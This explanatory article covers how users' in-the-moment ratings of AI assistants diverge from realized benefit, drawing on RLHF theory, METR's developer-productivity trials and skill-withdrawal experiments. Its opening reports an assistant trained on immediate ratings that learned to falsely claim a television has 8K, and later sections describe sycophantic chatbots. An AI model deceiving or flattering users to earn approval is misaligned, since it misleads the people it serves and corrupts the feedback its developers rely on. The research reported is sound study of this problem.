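# Measuring the gap between users' immediate approval of AI assistance and its realized benefit

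## Approval, benefit and how each is measured

People usually rate an AI assistant's help while they are using it or just afterwards, before they know how the help turned out. For example, a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, but cannot see the specifications. They ask a shopping assistant, which says that a certain set has 8K. The buyer orders the set and gives the assistant five stars. A week later the television arrives without 8K. The buyer's rating was honest, because the conversation had been quick, friendly and clear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a shopping experiment built around this case, in which an assistant trained on simulated ratings of this kind came to make the same false claim.

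Immediate approval is a user's rating (such as five stars), preference or stated satisfaction during or right after an interaction, before the user knows its consequences. Realized benefit is how much better off a person turns out to be than they would have been without the assistance, or with a different assistant. Developers would like to know the benefit, but they mostly measure approval because it is easy to collect and arrives within seconds. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will be good for them later. They think this is a poor assumption for assistants that people consult every day for years. Their paper is a literature synthesis and an argument, so it doesn't test the assumption, which would require studies that measure both approval and benefit.

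Continued use is also an inadequate measure of benefit, because people keep coming back to things they are addicted to. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms using recommender systems to pick the next video or post switched from clicks to retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, after finding that clicks diverged from users' longer-term interests.

### Why benefit needs a comparison

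The benefit of the assistant's advice is the difference between the buyer's outcome and the outcome the same buyer would have had without it. Nobody observes that second outcome, since the buyer buys one television once. Even if the television had been fine, the assistant might have done nothing for the buyer, who might have picked the same set from the shop's own listing. If the set was a letdown but every other set the buyer was considering was worse, the advice helped, even though the buyer is annoyed.

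To measure the benefit of an assistant, researchers usually assign it at random, so that the people who get it and the people who don't are alike on average in everything else. The results of those who go without it, the control group, are used to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, explains that economists rely on such trials because random assignment lets them attribute the difference in outcomes between the groups to the AI. If people choose whether to use an assistant, the difference in outcomes may only reflect differences between the people who chose it and those who didn't.

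Researchers can also randomize tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list real jobs waiting in their own projects, and a simulated coin flip then settled, job by job, whether the programmer could use AI tools. Their measure of the effect is a comparison in the plainest form:

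S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −50 percent would mean that jobs took half as long with AI allowed, and a positive value would mean that they took longer. The control condition matters here as much as it does for the television. A user deciding whether to use AI at all needs a comparison with no assistant, while a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to compare them with each other.

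A measured difference between groups is uncertain because a different sample of people would have given a slightly different number. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval around a difference includes zero, the study has not ruled out a true difference of zero.

A five-point satisfaction rating and a well-being questionnaire use different scales, so differences in their raw scores can't be compared directly. Cohen's d puts these differences on a common scale by dividing the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores within each group. For example, if two groups average 4.0 and 3.8, and individual scores typically vary by about 1 point around their group's average, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

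Correlation measures how closely two measures, such as early and late ratings from the same buyers, rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is unaffected by a uniform rise or fall in either one. If every buyer lowers their rating by one point after delivery, the correlation between early and late ratings is 1, even though every buyer is less happy.

### How ratings become training

Approval matters more because developers use it to train assistants as well as to track their performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences among its answers and use them to build a preference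 model, often called a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In each comparison, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. Consumer products also collect thumbs up and thumbs down, which some use for training and others only for evaluation.

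Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the same method, work through a real pair. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the person preferred the second answer. The preference model gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

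P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that A is chosen is one half when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when A scores one point higher, and about 88 percent when A scores two points higher. Training the preference model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so it is impossible to tell from comparisons whether both answers were good or both were bad.

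In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. They do this because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the preference model is imperfect, and heavy training will make the assistant drift toward whatever that model wrongly scores highly. A stronger penalty reduces the optimization pressure, which is how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

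The people who compare responses are often not the users. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce much of the preference data for the most popular models. A hired labeler who likes the confident answer about the television won't be the one using the television. RLHF is only one part of training today. Developers also reward models directly for checkable results in fields like mathematics, and they use other AI models to do some of the judging. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback is still central and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

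### Foresight and hindsight feedback

Immediate feedback is enough to judge an answer about who the president of South Africa is, because the labeler can look it up and later events won't change whether it was correct when given. A buyer rating advice about which television to get has to guess, because what they care about lies in the future. Feedback that depends on the rater's prediction of how the advice will turn out is called foresight feedback. Raters give hindsight feedback after seeing the outcome, whether real or simulated.

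The problem with foresight feedback is that the buyer's prediction of how the television will be depends partly on what the assistant has just told them. Suppose, for illustration, that a set with 8K is worth +1 to the buyer and a set without it −1, and that the buyer believes the set has 8K with probability p. The buyer then expects the purchase to be worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the assistant admits that the listing gives no resolution, p might be 0.5, and the expected value is 0. If the assistant falsely promises 8K, p might be 0.95, and the expected value is 0.9. The expected value is also 0.9 if the assistant finds a set that really has 8K and tells the buyer so.

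A buyer's rating before delivery reflects both how good the advice is and how good it makes the future look, and the buyer can't distinguish the two. An assistant can earn a higher rating by finding a better television or by talking up the one at hand, which is often easier. After delivery, the two assistants that tied at 0.9 score +1 and −1.

Liang and colleagues formally define foresight value as the utility a person can expect, averaged over the states of the world that the person believes in after the conversation. Hindsight value averages the same utility over states drawn from a model of the world that does not depend on what the assistant said. The argument depends on this independence. Simulated outcomes may be inaccurate, but as long as the errors are unrelated to the assistant's answer, the assistant gains nothing by describing the situation too favorably.

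Hindsight feedback still differs from realized benefit. A buyer who opens the box learns what they got but not what they would have bought otherwise. Luck also affects the feedback, because sound advice sometimes ends badly and the user may then rate it poorly.

### Falling ratings, misjudged gains and reversals

Studies of the gap between approval and benefit report three different kinds of finding, and people often run them together.

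Sometimes ratings fall once the outcome is known. In the shopping experiment, buyers who had used the assistant trained on immediate ratings rated their satisfaction again after learning whether the product met their requirement, and their average rating dropped. Such a drop means that the early ratings were too high, but it is not enough to choose between two assistants, because the other assistant's ratings might have dropped just as far.

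People also misjudge how much they gain from AI assistance. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied small chores such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted how long the chores would take with and without a chatbot. Another group was timed doing them, after being randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. The first group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier half of the tasks, the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower because typing or pasting in the question took longer than answering it. People predicted unaided times quite well, and nearly all of their error came from overestimating how fast they would be with the chatbot.

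That study measured perceived help with forecasts rather than ratings, and the forecasts came from different people than the timings did. It therefore shows that people on average expect too much help, but cannot show that any particular person misjudged the help they received. Becker and colleagues took both measures from the same people. After finishing their work, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, when it had lengthened it by 19 percent. Doing the work did not change their minds, because they still could not see how long the same jobs would have taken without AI. Wider research on coding assistants points in the same direction. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies of perceived productivity are more uniformly positive than studies with objective measures. It cautions that perceived and observed gains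 may not even be the same quantity.

A reversal is a case in which approval ranks two assistants or answers one way and realized benefit ranks them the other way. Ratings can drop, or users can overestimate their gains, while people still prefer the right assistant. Suppose assistant X averages 4.5 right after use and assistant Y averages 4.0. If both lose a point once the outcomes are known, X is still ahead, so the early ratings favored the better assistant. If X drops to 3.0 and Y stays at 4.0, the early ratings favored the worse one.

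Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, report something close to a gap between approval and benefit. They randomly assigned people to a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one, meaning one that tends to affirm the user's views or choices whether or not that is warranted. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful, but over three weeks its users were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one. This satisfaction was self-reported and concerns one part of life, so it is debatable how much worse off they were overall.

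Reversals matter most for training. The preference model learns only from differences between answers' scores, so an error that inflates both scores equally doesn't change what the assistant learns. A reversal flips the sign of the difference, so training makes the worse answer more likely, and more optimization pressure strengthens this effect.

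## Software developers who believed AI had made them faster

In the trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, programmers estimated how much AI changed their working time, and the researchers measured the actual change. As of May 2026, METR still knew of no other study with both a survey answer and a field measurement of the same quantity from the same people.

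All 16 programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. In the first half of 2025 they completed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. Based on the coin flip, they could use AI on 136 tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

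Before the coin flip, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, implying that AI would cut the time by 24 percent. Afterwards they reported a 20 percent saving, but the measured result was a 19 percent slowdown. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they expected to take 76 minutes with it, later believed they had taken 80, and actually took 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

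### How the trial measured time

The programmers logged their active working time on each task until they submitted the change, plus any time they spent on fixes after another developer had reviewed it. The outcome is therefore self-reported too, although the study casts doubt on self-reports of speedup. Programmers can time a task as they do it, but to judge whether AI sped them up, they have to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. The researchers also had screen recordings for many of the tasks, and the length of those recordings implied a 25 percent slowdown, against 24 percent from the programmers' own logs for the same tasks.

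METR assigned each task, rather than each programmer, to AI or no AI, so every programmer worked both ways and differences in skill between them had little effect on the comparison. If METR had split the 16 programmers into two groups of about eight, a few quick programmers in one group could have produced a difference of this size by chance. The programmers also had to write down each task before the coin flip that assigned it. Otherwise, those with AI might have split their work into smaller pieces, which would have raised the count of finished tasks without anyone getting more done.

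Chance still left the tasks that allowed AI looking slightly harder. The programmers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others, and a comparison of raw average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a 19 percent slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

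Assigning people to work with or without AI can also work, if there are more of them and they all do the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 engineers at Google in *How much does AI impact development speed?* Those with AI finished about 21 percent faster, although the confidence interval was wide. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because Google's engineers were editing code they had never seen, while METR's programmers were working on projects they knew very well.

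### Why AI slowed the work

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers already knew how to do most of the work, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay. The tools were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and on tasks that allowed AI they spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

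The remaining explanation is overoptimism. Using AI was optional, so programmers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. If they thought it was saving them a fifth of their time, they had no reason to stop, so the mistaken belief may have caused part of the slowdown.

The evidence went against six explanations, including that programmers hardly used AI when they could, that the editor was unfamiliar, and that the models were out of date. For the other ten, including lack of practice with Cursor, the evidence was mixed or missing. The only programmer who seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI, which suggested that the others just needed more time to learn. After publication, however, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, reported having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. With both included, the speedup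 among experienced users falls to about zero. These comparisons rest on few people and few tasks, and the researchers call them speculative.

### What a self-report can show

The programmers in the trial estimated how much faster AI had made them but did not rate Cursor or Claude, so the trial can't show that star ratings or thumbs-up votes are too generous. It does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, even on work they know well and after dozens of hours with the tool. A company that reports its staff's average estimate of time saved as actual time saved is relying on a judgment that was off by 39 percentage points in this trial.

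Some AI developers use such answers to assess the risks of their own models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey, but METR (2026) judged in a review of the report that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

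A satisfaction rating may partly reflect how much time users believe they saved, in which case a mistaken belief can distort the rating. But people can also be satisfied for other reasons. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied, while around 60 percent said it saved them less than an hour. The same engineers reported both their satisfaction and their time savings, but both were self-reported, so the survey can't establish whether even the modest savings were real.

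The programmers in METR's trial did predict fairly well which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. Asking users could therefore help identify which tasks suit an assistant, even if their answers are a poor guide to how much time it saves overall.

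### Whether easier work counts as a benefit

Programmers might reasonably accept slower work if AI makes it less tiring or more fun. The trial offers some support for this. One programmer told the researchers that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69 percent of the programmers kept using Cursor after the study ended. Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed fully explains this continued use. However, another programmer noticed no difference in effort, and the researchers list the trade of speed for ease among the explanations with unclear evidence.

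A slowdown doesn't prove that anyone was worse off, but the self-reports were still wrong, because the exit survey asked specifically about time. It also matters whether people know how much time they are giving up. A programmer might knowingly accept an extra 19 minutes on a 100-minute job because AI makes the work more pleasant, but one who thinks it saves 20 minutes hasn't made that choice and might choose differently if they knew. The programmer may also enjoy the easier work while someone else bears the delay, such as an employer who pays by the hour.

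### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more people. It covered 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18 percent for the returning programmers (confidence interval −38 to +9) and by −4 percent for the new recruits (−15 to +9), where a negative number means that AI saved time. The interval in the first trial was +2 to +39 percent.

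Both new intervals include zero. But METR thinks the estimates probably understate the savings, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing. More programmers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks because they wouldn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

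In a made-up example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of five tasks and four hours on each of the other five, for a total of 22.5 hours out of 100, or 22.5 percent. If the programmer holds back three of the tasks with large savings, the researchers see only seven tasks, on which AI saves 10.5 hours out of 70, or 15 percent. The coin flip is still fair and the estimate is right for those seven tasks, but it is too low for the programmer's work as a whole.

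This assumes that the programmers hold back tasks on which AI really would save a lot. The first trial gives reason to distrust their expectations, but it also found that those expectations were better at sorting tasks than at estimating the overall saving, and the sorting matters here. In a reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) similarly estimated that AI saved 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the programmers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate from 6 percent to about 20 percent. TFD chose these assumptions to lean toward a high number, so the 20 percent indicates how large the bias could be and is not a best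 guess.

Other problems made the second trial's results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people who would otherwise have accepted working without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Some ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

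The refusals make it harder to compare approval with benefit. The more people like a tool, the fewer will agree to work without it, so a trial that requires this will tend to lose the most enthusiastic users. Their refusal is strong evidence that they value the tool, but it doesn't show how much time the tool saves them, since the programmers in the first trial also believed they were saving time when they weren't. It also doesn't show why they dislike working without the tool, which may be partly because they are out of practice at working alone.

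METR still considers it likely that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The slowdown is best read as a result about experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer who took part in the first trial in February 2025 was already struck by how much more capable the models had become since then.

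### Reports of working three times as fast

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The trial results are easier to compare with these figures when expressed as speeds. Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even 38 percent less time, the most favorable end of that interval, means working only 1.6 times as fast. Working three times as fast would mean taking 67 percent less time. The gap is large, but wishful thinking can't explain all of it. The survey reached different people a few months later and asked about whatever they then used AI for, while the trial lacked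 many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

Speed and value also come apart for a reason that has nothing to do with misjudgment. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a display for their data in one hour, when it would have taken ten hours by hand. On that task they are ten times as fast. But without AI they would never have built it, because it wasn't worth ten hours to them. METR (2026) puts the general relationship like this:

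speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

People may choose different tasks once they have AI. Measuring the speedup only on tasks they would have done without it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Measuring it on the tasks they now choose can overstate the benefit, because it counts hours they would never have spent doing those tasks by hand. A respondent who truthfully reports working three times as fast on their current tasks may therefore be producing much less than three times the value.

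METR also has doubts about the value figures. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. The researchers examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. They could inspect the published work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean toward those with strong views about AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because nobody had to pay, the salaries were estimates, and much of the value of faster work goes to employers.

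Language models can also overestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, a coding agent, from seven of its staff in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because the model tended to overestimate the time needed without AI. When several of the staff estimated their own speedups, every answer was lower than the model's.

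### Measurements since the second trial

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) measured programmers' output instead of asking them about it. It followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026 and estimated that those who took up coding agents got 24 percent more code changes accepted into shared projects than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted through the four months. Most of these engineers already had access to other AI tools, so the estimate reflects the gain from adding agents. The engineers chose whether to use agents, which makes the estimate less reliable than one from a randomized trial, and the paper notes that an accepted change is not the same as the value it delivers.

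METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suit AI best. But the pilot can't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

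## Experiments that take the AI away and test people alone

A student who finishes homework faster with a chatbot may learn more from it than usual, or less. Nobody can tell which from the finished homework, or from how the student rates the chatbot. Researchers study this with a withdrawal design, in which they give people AI help, take it away and measure how well they do without it.

### The steps of a withdrawal design

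All participants first take a pretest without AI. Researchers can use it to check that the randomly assigned groups are equally able, and to exclude people who cannot do the task at all, which could be hard to detect once they have AI help.

In the practice phase, one group works with AI while a control group works on the same problems without it. Both groups practice and get tired, so neither improvement from practice nor decline from tiredness can explain a difference between them. The experimenters then take the AI away. Careful experimenters also remove something from the control group's screen, in case a change to the page is enough to make people do worse. Finally, both groups solve the same problems alone. These should be new problems, since people could otherwise score by remembering an answer the AI gave them.

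The result is easy to misread. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes tests for AI tools that check facts, and separates two quantities. In simplified form they are:

transfer effect = score alone after practice with AI − score alone after practice of another kind

removal cost = score with AI − score alone, after the same practice

Suppose a student scores 90 with a chatbot and 60 without it, a drop of 30 points. If the student would also have scored 60 after practicing alone, the transfer effect is zero, so the drop is not evidence that the chatbot did harm. Even a negative transfer effect may only mean that the AI group learned less than the control group, without anyone losing a skill they already had.

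### Highly rated professors and later courses

Universities had a similar problem long before chatbots, because they judge teaching largely by student evaluations, which students give before they know how well a course has prepared them for the next one. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared evaluations with students' results in later courses at the United States Air Force Academy, using records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007.

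The academy assigns students to professors at random within each required course, so good students cannot seek out good professors. Everyone teaching a course uses the same syllabus and exams. The mathematics professors also split the grading by question, with one marking question 1 for all students and another marking question 2, so a lenient professor can't raise their own students' scores. After introductory calculus, every student has to take further courses that build on it, even those planning to study humanities.

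Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but their students tended to do worse in later courses. The calculus professor who ranked last on later results ranked sixth in evaluations. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West report a weaker finding than this reversal, calling evaluations only "poor predictors" of later achievement.

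The professors saw the exams in advance, so they could spend class time on raising current scores at the expense of what students would need later. An assistant that answers homework questions could have a similar effect, but a study of professors can't show that it does.

### Fractions and reading with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems.

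People who had used AI solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group (d = −0.45). They also skipped 20 percent of the problems, while the control group skipped 11 percent.

This experiment had a serious flaw because it had no pretest. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This worked in the control group, but someone in the AI group who knew nothing about fractions could pass by copying three answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost, and would probably have scored lower on the final problems even if AI had no effect.

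Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. This time they lost about the same share of each group, 12 percent with AI and 13 percent without. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions the group had already seen, and removed the sidebar before the final problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent (d = −0.20, confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

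The second estimate deserves much more weight. It amounts to about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people, where the first experiment suggested one for every two. A third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Working alone, the AI group solved 76 percent of the questions, compared with 89 percent in the comparison group (d = −0.42), and skipped 8 percent, compared with 1 percent. Only 168 people remained after exclusions, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

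Some smaller problems remain. One of the three final fraction problems had also appeared during practice, so the score partly reflects how well people remembered it. In the second experiment, the instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. In the reading experiment, only the control group had a sidebar with tips for answering reading questions.

It is also unclear how far these scores measure skill. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in all three experiments the difference between groups in how many problems they skipped was about half the difference in how many they solved. Up to half of the apparent loss of ability could therefore come from people who didn't try. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, and people who have just been given a dozen answers may see little reason to work out the next one themselves. Liu and colleagues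 regard lower persistence as a harm in its own right, since people who give up get less practice. But it is a different harm from forgetting how to add fractions, and a small payment for correct answers might remove it.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers directly. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77 percent. This fits the idea that copying answers causes the harm, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent, far more than the control group, although neither group had any AI help. They must have differed from the start in some way that the three easy pretest problems did not detect. Those who asked for answers may also have been different to begin with.

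### School mathematics and programming

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly varied the kind of help students received with real coursework. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in fall 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practiced with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some with neither.

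KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems but did only about as well as the control group on the test. Anyone judging these tools by practice results alone would have ranked ordinary ChatGPT above unaided practice, even though it led to lower test scores.

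The students did not notice how little they had gained. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Like the programmers who thought AI had made them faster, they could see the work they had finished with help but not what they would have learned without it.

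Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that experiment who had used AI later understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had let the AI write or debug it for them. Shen and Tamkin randomized access to AI but not how people used it, so the comparison between people who delegated and people who stayed involved has the same weakness as the one between answer seekers and hint seekers.

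### Novice doctors who learned from AI

He et al. found the opposite. Their participants were medical trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital who were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a short workshop, the trainees judged whether a spot on the lung was cancerous in each of 30 chest scans. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or three years of follow-up.

One group of trainees had AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the other 15. The AI outlined the spot, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. A control group worked alone throughout. On the last 15 scans, those who had used AI were right 87.7 percent of the time, against 77.8 percent for the control group. That is about one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 15, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 to nearly 14 percentage points. The group that had used AI also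 caught more of the cancers, so its higher accuracy didn't come from calling more spots harmless.

In a separate experiment with 336 trainees, some had AI only during the workshop, where an instructor went through ten cases. That group later got 71.0 percent of all 30 scans right without AI, compared with 67.8 percent for trainees whose workshop had no AI. This gain of 3.2 percentage points is much smaller, and its interval almost reaches zero.

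These results are no less credible than the negative ones. He and colleagues registered their plans in advance, assigned people at random and used new scans for the part without AI. So the experiments together do not support a general claim that AI makes people less able, and the useful question is which differences between them explain the different results.

He and colleagues point first to the task. A trainee with AI still had the scan in view, saw which spot the AI's output referred to, and had to make the diagnosis, whereas someone with a fraction problem could paste in an answer without looking at the fractions. The trainees seemed to think for themselves, since they went against the AI in 14 percent of the cases where it was right and 76 percent of those where it was wrong. They also had an incentive to try, because the best 3 percent won a prize worth about 40 percent of a student's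 minimum monthly stipend, while Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same.

The control groups may matter just as much. In the fraction experiments, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution at once, so people without AI also got useful feedback. He and colleagues describe no such correction during the scans. Trainees without AI may have had little to learn from, while the others could compare their answers with the AI's, which were right on 25 of the 30 scans. If so, AI help would look better than practice without feedback but worse than practice with it.

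No experiment has varied these factors one by one. The subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because AI help has also worked in mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for people without help. Trattner also mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people with a decision-making task while it was available, and the researchers detected neither a loss nor a gain afterwards.

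### Logic puzzles and Othello

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had participants put six objects in order according to a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with AI help on sale, then alone again. Each purchase revealed the position of one object and cost part of a point, and points were worth money. The researchers randomly set a low price for some people and a high price for others, and gave a third group no AI.

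With practice, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 in the high-price group and by 1.32 in the low-price group. This order would be expected if cheap help gets in the way of learning, but even the difference between the no-AI and low-price groups falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Many people who could buy help never did, which makes any effect of the price harder to detect.

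Participants who bought help were slower later than those who didn't, but they chose whether to buy it, so the help may not have caused the difference. Across all 124 participants, those who spent a larger share of their time thinking before first asking for help tended to improve more. How often they asked made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for initial ability. Wu and colleagues also used participants' speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last, and this overestimated the speed of those who had bought help.

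In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs and whoever has more at the end wins. Players finished one game from a set position while chatting with an assistant that had access to the best next move, then played two similar games alone. A control group had no assistant.

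In the first game, players with the assistant ended with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for the control group. When they played without it, they led by 0.25 discs (interval −0.58 to +1.09), so the assistant had no clear lasting effect in either direction. Among players who had the assistant, those who scored higher with it tended to score lower without it (correlation −0.31).

Players who asked the assistant directly for the next move tended to finish with more discs in the assisted game but fewer later, when they played alone. Players who explained their own thinking to the assistant did no better in the assisted game but tended to do better alone. Li and colleagues do not claim that explaining caused the improvement, since attentive players may be more likely to explain their thinking. The negative correlation also does not show that the assistant harmed anyone, because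 the average player did as well afterwards as the control group. But someone who used the assisted scores to identify the players who had learned most would tend to choose the wrong ones.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can also take AI away by blocking it for people who already use it every day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for fourteen days for half of the participants and for one day for the other half.

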